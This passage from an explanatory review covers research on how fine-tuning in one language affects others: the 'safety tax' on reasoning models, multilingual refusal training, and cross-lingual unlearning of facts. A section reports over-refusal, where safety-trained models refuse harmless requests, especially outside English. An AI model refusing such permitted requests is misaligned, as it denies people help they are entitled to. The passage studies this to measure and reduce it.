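But the result depended on how the target language was specified. The translation models used a special code for each language, and the Indonesian code never appeared in the fine-tuning. A general-purpose model of similar size, with half a billion weights, took written instructions that named the language instead. Its English-to-Indonesian score rose from 11.8 to 19.2, presumably because training on Malay helped. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model with codes, it reached only 14.0. Relatedness could therefore help, provided the model could still identify the target language.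 Since Indonesian was the only language missing from this collection, the experiment cannot show whether a distant language would have fared better or worse.

Every sentence pair in the smaller collection included English. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama was therefore trained to translate German into English and English into Czech, but never German into Czech. On combinations like German to Czech, it answered in the right language 85.1% of the time before fine-tuning and only 22.1% afterwards. It had apparently learned to translate anything in German into English, although its training had included both German and Czech.

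Liu and Niehues repeated the fine-tuning with instructions written in the target language, such as Czech for a request for Czech. The model then answered in the right language 82.0% of the time and did no worse on the directions it had been trained on. Llama's refusal training, which used only English examples, may have taught it a similar shortcut. Because Liu and Niehues changed the instructions during fine-tuning, their result shows how to prevent the loss, but not whether a new prompt could reverse it.

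### Learning one language after another

Bilingual people often learn their second language years after their first, and researchers can similarly train a model on one language and then another. The small models that Arnett and colleagues switched entirely to a second language kept some trace of the first. In a model trained on English and then Dutch, an English sentence with a particular construction still made the same construction more likely in Dutch.

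The effect was weaker than in models that had kept both languages. It survived in all the Dutch and Spanish models, but not in most of the Polish and Greek ones. One explanation is that training on Dutch uses much of the grammar the model had learned from English. Greek uses less of it, and its different alphabet may weaken the effect further. Here too, relatedness seems to protect a language from loss, at least when no one is trying to suppress it.

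Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, tested more languages but prevented this kind of forgetting by keeping the first language in the training throughout. They trained small models on one of 15 first languages, from German to Japanese, and added English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000 steps. They gave each model 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence it assigned a higher probability. They counted a pair as harm from the first language if a model trained only on English got it right and the bilingual model got it wrong, and as help if the reverse happened.

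The later a model started English, the more strongly the harm from its first language correlated with the grammatical distance between the two languages. The strength of the correlation rose from 0.37, which was not significant, to 0.74. Models that started late also had less training in English, which would cause extra errors anyway, but this does not explain why distant first languages did more harm. The order of training also mattered, since the other language did less harm when the researchers used the same amounts of text but mixed the languages from the beginning.

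They also tested the role of script by rewriting seven of the first languages in the Latin alphabet. Those languages then helped English more. The harm also seemed to increase, but with only seven languages the change was not significant. The experiment supports the view that a shared script makes it easier for one language to affect another, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation because the languages stayed the same.

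Issam and colleagues also tested what happens when a translation into the first language is put in front of each English pair. This is closer to what happens to a bilingual who has just heard the other language, because the model's weights do not change. Translations into German, French or Spanish tended to help, while translations into Japanese, Korean or Thai tended to cause errors. These errors show interference during use, but distant languages caused more of it, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Some of the errors may also have been plain confusion, since an unrelated sentence in the first language did more harm than a translation, and a translation with its words in random order did the most harm.

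## What does safety fine-tuning cost a model, and in which languages?

Learning one language can harm another even when nobody intends to suppress anything. Safety fine-tuning adds deliberate suppression, and researchers have found, mostly through tests in English, that it can have large side effects.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when developers train a model to reason and then train it to refuse harmful requests. They mainly used s1.1-32B, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on worked solutions to hard problems.

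They fine-tuned this model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, going through the set five times in only 10 to 15 minutes on eight specialised chips. They tried two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, every answer starts with the same short piece of reasoning and then refuses. In SafeChain, the reasoning is long and varied. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved and the percentage of harmful test questions it answered harmfully. AIME24 and MATH500 contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

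| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues call this drop in ability the safety tax. DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe but lowered its accuracy by 31 points, leaving it worse at these problems than Qwen had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model also lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal.

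After training on the same brief thought a thousand times, the model might have stopped reasoning at length, even on problems that require it, without losing any mathematical knowledge. Whether such losses in performance can be reversed is a separate question.

### Can better training data remove the tax?

Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of one of the other models, a version of Qwen that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, by only 1 point. A larger model from the same DeepSeek family had written the SafeChain answers, so Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own writing. However, the share of the model's answers that were harmful fell only from 51% to 42%, so the GPQA score may have dropped so little because the model learned little from the training.

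Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training s1.1-7B on the DirectRefusal safety dataset, they had the model rewrite the dataset's reasoning and refusals in its own words. Training on the original data lowered the model's average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten data lowered it to 48.7%, avoiding about three-quarters of the loss. The model trained on rewritten data was nearly as safe, giving safe responses 96.3% of the time compared with 99.5% for the one trained on the original. Rewriting also helped the larger s1.1-32B, which fell from 68.4% to 60.1% instead of 47.0%. Rewriting another safety dataset, STAR-1, avoided only 3 of the 17 points that s1.1-7B lost when trained on the original version.

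Another experiment used 600 training examples throughout and varied how many of them the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. This is good evidence that the wording of the examples matters. But rewriting also replaces one fixed thought with hundreds of different ones, and that variety might help even if the style were not the model's own.

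Xie and colleagues also found that the more a model's answers to mathematics problems differed from the original model's, the more accuracy it lost. This is weaker evidence, because a model that can no longer solve the problems will write different answers anyway.

A newer method avoids nearly all of the loss in ability. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models generate their own answers, which another model scored for safety, consistency and usefulness. They added mathematics and coding problems to the training, and removed the part of each safety gradient that conflicted with the gradient for reasoning, much as translation researchers had done with conflicts between languages. The average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8% in a model with 7 billion parameters and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% in one with 14 billion. The smaller model's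 average safety score rose from 44% to 93%.

The gradient correction seems to explain only a small part of this success. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 93.1% of MATH500 problems with it and 90.6% without it. Even STAR-1 lowered this model's scores by only 4 points on average. The tests differed from those of Xie and colleagues, but the size of the tax clearly depends on the model and the training method as well as on how much the model learns to refuse.

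### Refusal training in twelve languages

The English results don't show where the damage would appear in a multilingual model. The closest test is the study by Krasnodębska and colleagues that supplied the example of Llama losing its German. They built a dataset, RefusEU, in twelve European languages: English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Each language has a training set the same size as the English one, plus another 1,400 harmful questions for testing that cover 14 kinds of harm. The 70-billion-parameter Llama generated the refusals, and a version of the same model that doesn't refuse generated the answers to avoid.

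They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on four mixtures: English alone, the six languages with the most text available (the first six in the list), all twelve languages, and all except English. They also trained the smaller model on each language separately. Both models started with their refusals removed, so that the new training could restore them.

Training the models to refuse harmful requests in some languages also made them refuse in many others. The smaller model gave harmful answers to 59% of the test questions on average before training, and to less than 4% after training on any of the four mixtures. English-only training worked less well in some languages for the larger model, which still gave harmful answers to 14% of the Slovak questions and 20% of the Slovenian ones, compared with about 1% in each after training on all twelve languages.

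English-only training barely changed the models' knowledge, as measured by Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam translated into many languages. The smaller model averaged 52.35% before training and 52.36% afterwards. This average covers nine of the twelve languages plus Chinese and Korean, and no language's score changed by more than 0.4 points. The larger model's score went from 72.97% to 72.88%.

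Language consistency, the share of answers in the language of the question, changed much more. The table shows the percentages for the smaller model.

| Language | Before training | English only | Six high-resource languages | All twelve | All except English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.1 | 44.6 | 58.1 | 56.9 | 28.6 |
| French | 97.9 | 95.1 | 97.4 | 22.3 | 77.0 |
| Spanish | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
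| Portuguese | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 59.6 | 83.2 |
| Polish | 91.1 | 75.9 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 82.9 |
| Czech | 82.1 | 40.8 | 90.4 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Slovak | 73.8 | 23.4 | 56.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Slovenian | 87.1 | 43.7 | 71.8 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Latvian | 82.4 | 53.2 | 44.1 | 65.7 | 34.5 |

German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian each fell by 41 to 50 points after English-only training. Being left out of the training doesn't by itself explain these drops, because French hardly changed when the training used only English and fell to 22.3% when the training included French.

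One possible reason is that the formula for preference training compares only the refusal with the harmful answer. Both answers to a French question are in French, so the formula does not reward answering in French rather than English. For example, if the probability of the French refusal falls from 20% to 10% and that of the French harmful answer falls from 40% to 1%, the formula treats the change as a large improvement, although 49 percentage points have moved to answers that appear nowhere in the training data. Some of those answers could be refusals in English. However, this is a single unusual result in French, so it could also be due to chance.

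### What did the model actually lose?

These percentages come from the harmful test questions. The exact starting figure for Slovak, 73.79%, corresponds to 1,033 of the 1,400. The percentages therefore mostly show which language a trained model refuses in. It may answer a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, in a different language.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest of the publicly available models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, and it replied in German to less than 1% of the German questions. It almost always refused with the same English sentence, so we can infer very little about its German from that figure.

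The same tendency might explain why English-only training made the smaller Llama safer than the larger one outside English. If the smaller model switches to English when given a harmful Slovak question, it can use the refusals it learned in English, whereas the larger model stays in Slovak, in which it wasn't trained to refuse.

The grades for everyday writing tasks would be better evidence about ordinary language use. After English-only training, the smaller Llama's average fluency in Slovak rose from 1.9 to 2.3 out of 5, while its correctness fell from 1.9 to 1.1. If the model had started answering in English, its Slovak fluency grades should have been low too. It would fit the pattern better if the model was refusing harmless tasks in good Slovak. But these grades may contain errors. After training without English, the published averages for fluency and correctness are identical to two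 decimal places in each of the six high-resource languages, which is very unlikely unless someone copied a column.

The knowledge test does not settle the matter either. A model can pick the right letter in a Czech multiple-choice question without being able to write a Czech sentence. The test also left out Slovak, Slovenian and Latvian, so there is no knowledge score for two of the four languages that lost the most consistency.

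Another weakness is that the smaller Llama was already unreliable in several languages before the new training. This model, a community version called NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, may differ from Meta's original in more ways than the missing refusals. The larger Llama stayed almost perfectly consistent in nearly every language under all four mixtures, so the damage could be specific to a small model that was already unreliable.

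### Did related languages lose more?

The single-language runs test relatedness better than English-only training does, because the training language varies. They give the relatedness hypothesis little support. After training on German alone, the model answered only 17% of German questions in German, compared with 68% after training on Italian alone. Training on Lithuanian reduced Polish to 5%. Training on Italian left Polish at 91%, and Czech rose from 82% to 92%.

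The four Slavic languages allow a rough comparison by family. Their consistency averaged 32% after training on another Slavic language and 36% after training on a language outside the family. If sharing a family made a language more vulnerable, the first figure should be clearly lower. The two are close, and the results behind each average vary enormously.

All twelve languages use the Latin alphabet, so script cannot explain the differences, and the study cannot test the prediction that suppression spreads most easily between languages that share a script.

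The amount of text a model has seen in a language seems to matter more. After English-only training, consistency fell by an average of about 10 points in the six high-resource languages and about 35 in the other six. Spanish stayed at or above 91% in every run. German is an obvious exception, so this is only a tendency, but it is the opposite of what the first of the five tests requires. English stayed at or above 99.8% throughout, though this means little if the usual mistake was to switch into English.

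### Larger losses after broader training

Global MMLU might have stayed level because the RefusEU training was light. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) reported larger changes in *How I Aligned Your Model*, after training models on refusals in 44 languages. They replaced the harmful words in harmful English requests with blanks, translated these templates, and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless words in each language. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, therefore contains pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, and a model should refuse one request in each pair and answer the other.

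They first used supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, followed by preference training. The table shows the percentages before and after the supervised stage for models that already had their developers' full training. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K contains school-level math word problems.

| Model | MMLU, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
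|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 → 65.2 | 84.0 → 67.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 67.1 → 60.6 | 83.0 → 75.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 70.2 → 63.1 | 80.2 → 72.8 |
| Apertus-8B-2509 | 61.6 → 60.1 | 63.3 → 50.3 |

The older version of Apertus, a Swiss model, was the only one that lost little on MMLU, but it still lost 13 points in mathematics. Preference training did not undo Llama's losses, and the model scored 63.6% on MMLU and 68.5% on GSM8K afterwards. Neuwinger and colleagues do not break these scores down by language, so the results cannot show whether the losses differed between languages.

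It is also unclear how much of the loss the refusals caused. General instruction data made up 73.5% of the training signal, and Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that its quality may have contributed. They trained some models on the safety data alone, but these were base models, which had only learned to predict text. The base Apertus-v1.5 fell from 67.6% to 66.8% on GSM8K with safety data alone, and to 58.0% with the full mixture. Safety data alone left the base Llama's mathematics score almost unchanged and improved Olmo's. The older Apertus got worse at mathematics either way, but the general data protected its knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 59.1% with the mixture and to 52.6% with safety data alone.

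Llama's large drop in mathematics may therefore come mostly from replacing Meta's training with less effective training. Meta's training had raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56.0% to 84.0%, and the new training undid more than half of that gain. Any fine-tuning on weaker data could do the same, even if the data contained no refusals.

A study that trained models on little general data would help to separate the two causes. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in several languages. Attempts to manipulate the models into giving harmful answers then succeeded more often, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing ambiguous refusals from the training data reduced or reversed this increase, but the models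 still did worse on GSM8K. Here the mathematics loss did follow training on refusals, though the style of o1-mini's answers could again be part of the reason.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a stuck computer program because the request contains the word "kill". The model still has the knowledge, but the user does not get the answer.

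A model can quickly learn to refuse harmless questions. The original s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless questions in XSTest, which are designed to look dangerous. After training on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal, it refused about half of those questions, and Xie and colleagues found almost the same rate after only ten examples. Those ten also raised its average safety score from 38% to 89%.

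Including harmless questions in safety training reduces over-refusal. Sun and colleagues found that their method raised over-refusal from 5% to 48% without such questions, and to 22% with them. The model's reasoning scores had stayed about level, so a model can keep its mathematical ability after safety training and still become less helpful.

Over-refusal is also one of the few side effects of safety fine-tuning that researchers have compared between English and other languages. The next table shows how often models refused the harmless requests that Neuwinger and colleagues derived from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. The last column gives the average across all the other languages.

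| Model and stage | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| After supervised training | 10.3% | 28.4% |
| After preference training | 10.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| After supervised training | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| After preference training | 5.8% | 5.3% |

Olmo's refusal rate rose sharply in languages other than English but stayed the same in English. On a second set of requests, its refusal rate in other languages rose similarly, from 3% to 20%, while Llama's did not rise. Olmo may have learned to refuse requests of a certain form without being proficient enough in its weaker languages to detect the words that made a request harmless.

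Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. But mislabelled requests would not easily explain why Olmo's refusal rate changed little in English but a lot in other languages. The training covered many languages, so the increase in other languages may not have spread from English.

### Why refusals spread more easily than damage

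Languages seem to share some of the internal connections that produce refusals. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for connections that were more active when a model refused a harmful request than when it handled an ordinary one. They tested English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Italian, and found a small set of connections common to English and each of the others.

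To check that the shared connections mattered, the researchers replaced their activity with the level usual for harmless requests. Llama's rate of harmful answers in the other languages rose from 31% to 53% on one test. Interfering with the same number of random connections changed almost nothing. In a Qwen model, disrupting the shared connections did more damage than disrupting the complete set for each language, which is hard to explain if the method works as intended. The exact percentages should therefore be treated with some caution, but in both models disrupting the shared connections had a much larger effect than disrupting random ones.

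Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters associated with the English refusal connections, less than 1% of the total. On average, refusals improved in all the languages they tested, including languages left out of the training. Llama's score went from 40.7% to 40.9% on a multilingual mathematics test and from 51.9% to 51.4% on a multilingual knowledge test. Training all the parameters changed these scores more. Refusals can therefore spread between languages through shared components while most of the model's knowledge stays intact.

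Training a random set of connections of the same size improved safety much less in most cases, so the number of parameters was not the only thing that mattered. The gradient account of interference would explain this if the English and Swahili gradients for refusing largely agree on the selected connections, and the gradients for other abilities depend mostly on the rest of the network. But Miao and colleagues did not measure the gradients in this way.

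Sharing between languages does not guarantee that safety training will transfer. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, fine-tuned small models on safety data in English or in both English and Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian, and made some of them worse. Adding Italian data did not reliably fix this.

Krasnodębska and colleagues report that safety spreads better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. After training on Czech alone, the smaller Llama gave harmful answers to 3.9% of Polish questions. After training on Polish alone, it gave harmful answers to 5.6% of Czech questions and 19.6% of Latvian ones. But training on English alone led to lower rates in both Polish (2.0%) and Czech (2.4%), and training on French alone did about as well as English.

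Across the four Slavic languages, the average rate of harmful answers was 8.0% after safety training on another Slavic language and 10.3% after safety training on a language outside the family. This small advantage comes entirely from Lithuanian and Latvian, which were poor sources of safety training for almost every language. Without them, the 10.3% falls to 7.0%. A related language can be a good source, but the amount and quality of text in the source language may matter more than whether the languages are related.

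Fine-tuning can also change a model's safety while leaving its general ability about the same, even when the training doesn't target safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports on six small models fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, translated into nine languages. One Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after training on the Portuguese version. The same model usually became more cautious in English after training in another language.

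These changes had no consistent relationship with scores on a short version of MMLU. Some of the models that became more compliant with harmful requests scored higher, and one scored lower. Compliance rates outside English often started low, so even a fourfold increase can be small in absolute terms. But if harmless training in Portuguese can change how a model responds to harmful requests without a matching change in what it knows, refusal rates are a poor guide to how well the model still handles the language.

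## Does removing knowledge in one language damage related languages?

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a wide range of requests, so it is hard to tell which later changes are side effects. Unlearning is easier to study because researchers choose exactly which facts the model should lose and which language to train it in. They can then test the model on the same facts in other languages, on facts it should have kept, and on ordinary text.

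If a model unlearns a fact in English and can no longer produce it in French, the forgetting has spread, which is usually the goal. If the model also gets worse at other facts in French, or at French itself, the unlearning has caused damage. The hypothesis is about damage, but studies of unlearning across languages have mostly focused on the spread of forgetting.

### Three ways to make a model forget

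Most of these studies use TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, supposedly was born in Kuwait City and won the Prix Goncourt. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from the experiment.

Researchers first fine-tune a model on data about all 200 authors. They then train it to forget some of the authors (the forget set) while remembering the rest (the retain set). The forget set is often only two authors, or 1% of the data. The researchers also fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the retain set alone. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves like this copy, which never learned about the authors in the forget set.

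The simplest of the common methods is gradient difference:

loss = −CE(forget set) + CE(retain set)

CE, or cross-entropy, is the model's average surprisal at the correct answers. Training lowers the total, so it makes the answers in the forget set less probable and those in the retain set more probable. Because surprisal has no upper limit, training can keep making a forgotten answer less probable long after the model has stopped giving it.

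Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is designed to avoid this:

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^β)

Here x is a question from the forget set and y is its correct answer, while π and π₀ are again the probabilities from the model in training and from a frozen one. The loss approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable. If r is the ratio π/π₀ and β is 1, the formula pushes down the logarithm of the answer's probability with a strength of 2r/(1 + r). This strength is 1 when r is 1 but only about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less probable, whereas gradient difference continues to push at full strength.

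The third method is direct preference optimisation, which was also used to train Llama to refuse. Here the chosen answer is a reply such as "I don't know" and the rejected answer is the true one, so the model learns a replacement answer as well as which answer to avoid.

### Forgetting spreads most easily within a script

Choi and colleagues reported in 2024 that facts unlearned in one language could remain available in others. Lu and Koehn then found that false information taught to a model in one language spread to others, and that unlearning it in English did not remove it from every language. They attributed the differences between languages mainly to how much text each one has.

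In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) looked for other explanations. They translated TOFU from English into French, Russian, Farsi, Hindi, Arabic, Hebrew, Japanese, Korean and Indonesian. They fine-tuned Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on all ten versions and then removed knowledge of two authors in one language at a time. The table shows the average probability per token, in percent, that the model gave to the correct answers.

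| Model | Forgotten facts, unlearned language | Forgotten facts, other languages | Retained facts, unlearned language | Retained facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| After gradient difference | 1 | 60 | 74 | 87 |
| After NPO | 29 | 85 | 93 | 94 |

Forgetting spread only partially to other languages. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, for example, the model answered an English question about Al-Kuwaiti's awards with an invented "Pearl of the Persia award", but it still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

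Farashah and colleagues then used a database of linguistic features to check whether forgetting spread further between similar languages. Distance in grammar best predicted how much of the forgotten knowledge survived, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method, so it accounts for 12 to 16% of the variation. Differences in the languages' sets of speech sounds predicted less (0.22 to 0.30), and differences in how those sounds behave predicted almost nothing. The correlations with grammar are statistically significant, but the 90 language pairs are drawn from only ten languages, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent observations.

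Script was not among the three distances, but it seems to matter at least as much. English, French and Indonesian all use the Latin alphabet, though Indonesian is not related to the other two. After unlearning with gradient difference in one of these languages, the forgotten answers had an average probability of 29% in the other two, compared with 62% across all the remaining language pairs. There are exceptions, such as English and Korean, which share neither family nor script. Unlearning in either language lowered the probability of the answers in the other to about 30%.

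Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, chose languages that would separate the influence of family from that of script. German shares family and script with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They taught the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 about the authors in one language, then made it unlearn two of those authors, in the same language or another, by training it to say that it didn't know. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 by checking whether it and the correct answer implied each other. The table shows how the score for the two unlearned authors changed when the questions were in the language the model had originally learned about them in.

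| Facts taught in | Score before | English unlearning | Chinese unlearning | German unlearning | Russian unlearning | Turkish unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Scores on facts taught in German fell 41 points after unlearning in English, but only 3 after unlearning in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting spreads best when languages share both family and script. But unlearning in English lowered scores on facts taught in Turkish by 55 points and on facts taught in Russian by only 10, although Russian is distantly related to English and Turkish is not.

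They also taught Qwen the facts in all five languages at once, which allows a fairer comparison because it could then answer well in every language. Sorting the 20 combinations of unlearned and tested language by family and script gives these average losses:

| | Same script | Different script |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| Different family | 34.8 | 10.5 |

A shared script added about 25 points, and a shared language family added 6 or 7. These averages come from only five languages, and Chinese accounts for most of the cell with the smallest loss, so the exact figures would probably change with other languages.

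Unlearning also spreads more strongly from languages that are common in the original training data, according to Xiang and colleagues, who name English and Chinese. Their table supports this for English, but unlearning in Chinese affected the other languages about as little as unlearning in Russian did. English was less dominant in Qwen, which a Chinese company developed, than in Google's Gemma 2. In single runs with Gemma, facts taught in Chinese lost 42 of their 91 points after unlearning in English, compared with none in Qwen.

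Unlearning in one language can damage a model's answers in another even if the model was already poor at answering in the language of unlearning. Before unlearning, Qwen scored only 11 on English questions about facts it had been taught in Turkish, yet unlearning those facts in English removed more than half of its ability to answer in Turkish.

Like interference during training, the spread of forgetting is often one-sided, so relatedness cannot fully explain it. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a version of gradient difference to make Llama 3.1 unlearn facts about recent events. After unlearning in English, the model's answers in Bengali had almost no overlap with the correct ones (0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1), but after unlearning in Bengali, the overlap in English was still 0.519.

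### Testing script with the same language

The largest of these studies covers 174 combinations of language and script. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, point out that a method can look as if it spreads forgetting well simply because it has damaged the model more. They therefore stopped the training once the model had lost about 95% of what it had learned in the language of unlearning, and measured how much remained elsewhere:

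R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Here p_FT is the probability of the correct answer before unlearning, p_U is the probability after unlearning, and p_O is the probability in a model that never learned the facts. An R of 0.5 means that half of the acquired knowledge is still available.

Even with this control, the results varied widely by unlearning method. When both the question and the answer were in a language that the unlearning had not used, SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, removed 82% of the acquired knowledge on average. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set, removed 64%. Gradient difference removed 111%, so the correct answers became less probable than in a model that had never seen them.

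Skow and colleagues also ran experiments with sets of six languages, unlearning in up to three and testing the rest. After unlearning in three languages, models kept 25 to 35% of the knowledge in the other three when all six used the Latin alphabet, and 41 to 54% when the set used several scripts. The Latin-alphabet set contained English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish and Vietnamese, which mostly come from different families. The two sets differ in more than script, but the result is consistent with the pattern in Qwen.

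Hindi provides a better test, because people can write the same sentence in its usual script, Devanagari, or in the Latin alphabet, without changing the language family or grammar. In one example, a model unlearned an invented author's genre from a question in romanised Hindi. The correct answer was always in Devanagari. Its probability fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was romanised, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari.

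Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found a similar difference with UNLEARN, their method for identifying and removing the directions in a model's weights that matter most for the chosen facts. After Llama 3 had unlearned 20 authors in English, it passed TOFU's statistical test for forgetting in Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but not in Hindi in its own script. Bad translations are unlikely to explain the difference, because bilingual reviewers approved more than 93% of the translations they checked in every version. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Lizzo and Heck use this result to argue that a single test in one language cannot show that private information is inaccessible.

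Part of the effect of script may come from names. Almost every TOFU question contains an author's name, which looks nearly the same in English, French and Indonesian but different in Japanese or Devanagari script. If a model mostly learns not to answer when a question contains the tokens in "Basil Mahfouz", the forgetting will spread to any language that uses those tokens. These languages would then be affected together because they write the name alike, rather than because of any deeper similarity.

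Forgetting also spreads more easily when the target is a habit rather than a fact. Farashah and colleagues trained Aya-Expanse to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited a national stereotype, such as which nationality a wealthy person has. Training in English greatly reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. Like a refusal, "Unknown" fits many more questions than a fact such as an author's birthplace does.

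### Does other knowledge suffer?

Gradient difference lowered the average probability of facts that Aya-Expanse was supposed to keep by 20 points in the language of unlearning and by 8 in the others (see the first table). Farashah and colleagues observe that these losses follow the same pattern across languages as the intended forgetting. The clearest example is Japanese and Korean, which have very similar grammar but different scripts. Unlearning in either one lowered the probability of retained facts in the other by 14 or 15 points, more than in any other pair.

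Relatedness predicts the damage poorly overall. Languages in the same family as the unlearned one lost 7 points on average, and languages from other families lost 8. English, French and Indonesian, which share a script, lost 9 points when the unlearning was in another of the three, compared with 8 for the remaining pairs. The intended forgetting had spread much more among these three languages than elsewhere. Sharing a script therefore helped the forgetting spread without adding much damage.

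To see whether the model got worse at ordinary text, Farashah and colleagues measured its perplexity on 500 sentences from the web in each language:

perplexity = exp(average surprisal per token)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Unlearning in English raised perplexity by an average of 0.55 across the ten languages, and unlearning in Farsi raised it by 1.44. In six cases, perplexity rose most in the language of unlearning. In the other four, it rose most in Indonesian after unlearning in English or French, in Farsi after unlearning in Hindi, and in Japanese after unlearning in Korean.

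The languages in each of these pairs share a script, a family or grammatical features. But with three kinds of relatedness to choose from, it is easy to find a connection after seeing the result. Rises in perplexity are also hard to compare between languages, because a model splits some languages into more tokens than others and starts with a different perplexity in each.

Xiang and colleagues found almost no damage to the facts the model was meant to keep. When Qwen learned facts in German and was then trained in English to forget some of them, its score fell 41 points on the authors it was meant to forget and 1 point on the others. When it had learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning in one language never lowered its score on the retained facts in another by more than 2 points. These changes were so small that Xiang and colleagues left them out of their main analysis.

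The unlearning method alone could explain why the two studies disagree, although they also used different models and different numbers of languages. When Farashah and colleagues replaced gradient difference with NPO and kept the model, languages and measure the same, the retained facts in other languages lost less than 1 point instead of 8. But after NPO, the model still gave the answers it was meant to forget a probability of 29% in the language of unlearning, compared with 1% after gradient difference and 12% in a model that had never learned them. Incomplete unlearning may therefore account for some of the smaller loss.

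The measures differ too. The probability of a correct answer can fall from 95% to 87% and still be the highest, so a model may write exactly what it wrote before. Xiang and colleagues scored only the written answer and would have missed such a change. They also trained more cautiously. Their learning rate was a quarter of the one used for Aya-Expanse, they included ten retained examples for every forgotten one, and they penalised the model for changing its predictions on the retained facts. It could therefore be true both that gradient difference slightly lowers the probability of correct answers about other facts and that a more careful method has little effect on what the model writes.

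### When a model has to forget more

Both of those studies removed knowledge of only two authors out of 200. Shao and colleagues set a much harder task. They taught Llama 3.1 pairs of similar facts in ten languages, such as the damage caused by Hurricane Helene and by Hurricane Milton. They then trained the model in a single language to forget one fact in each pair and keep the other.

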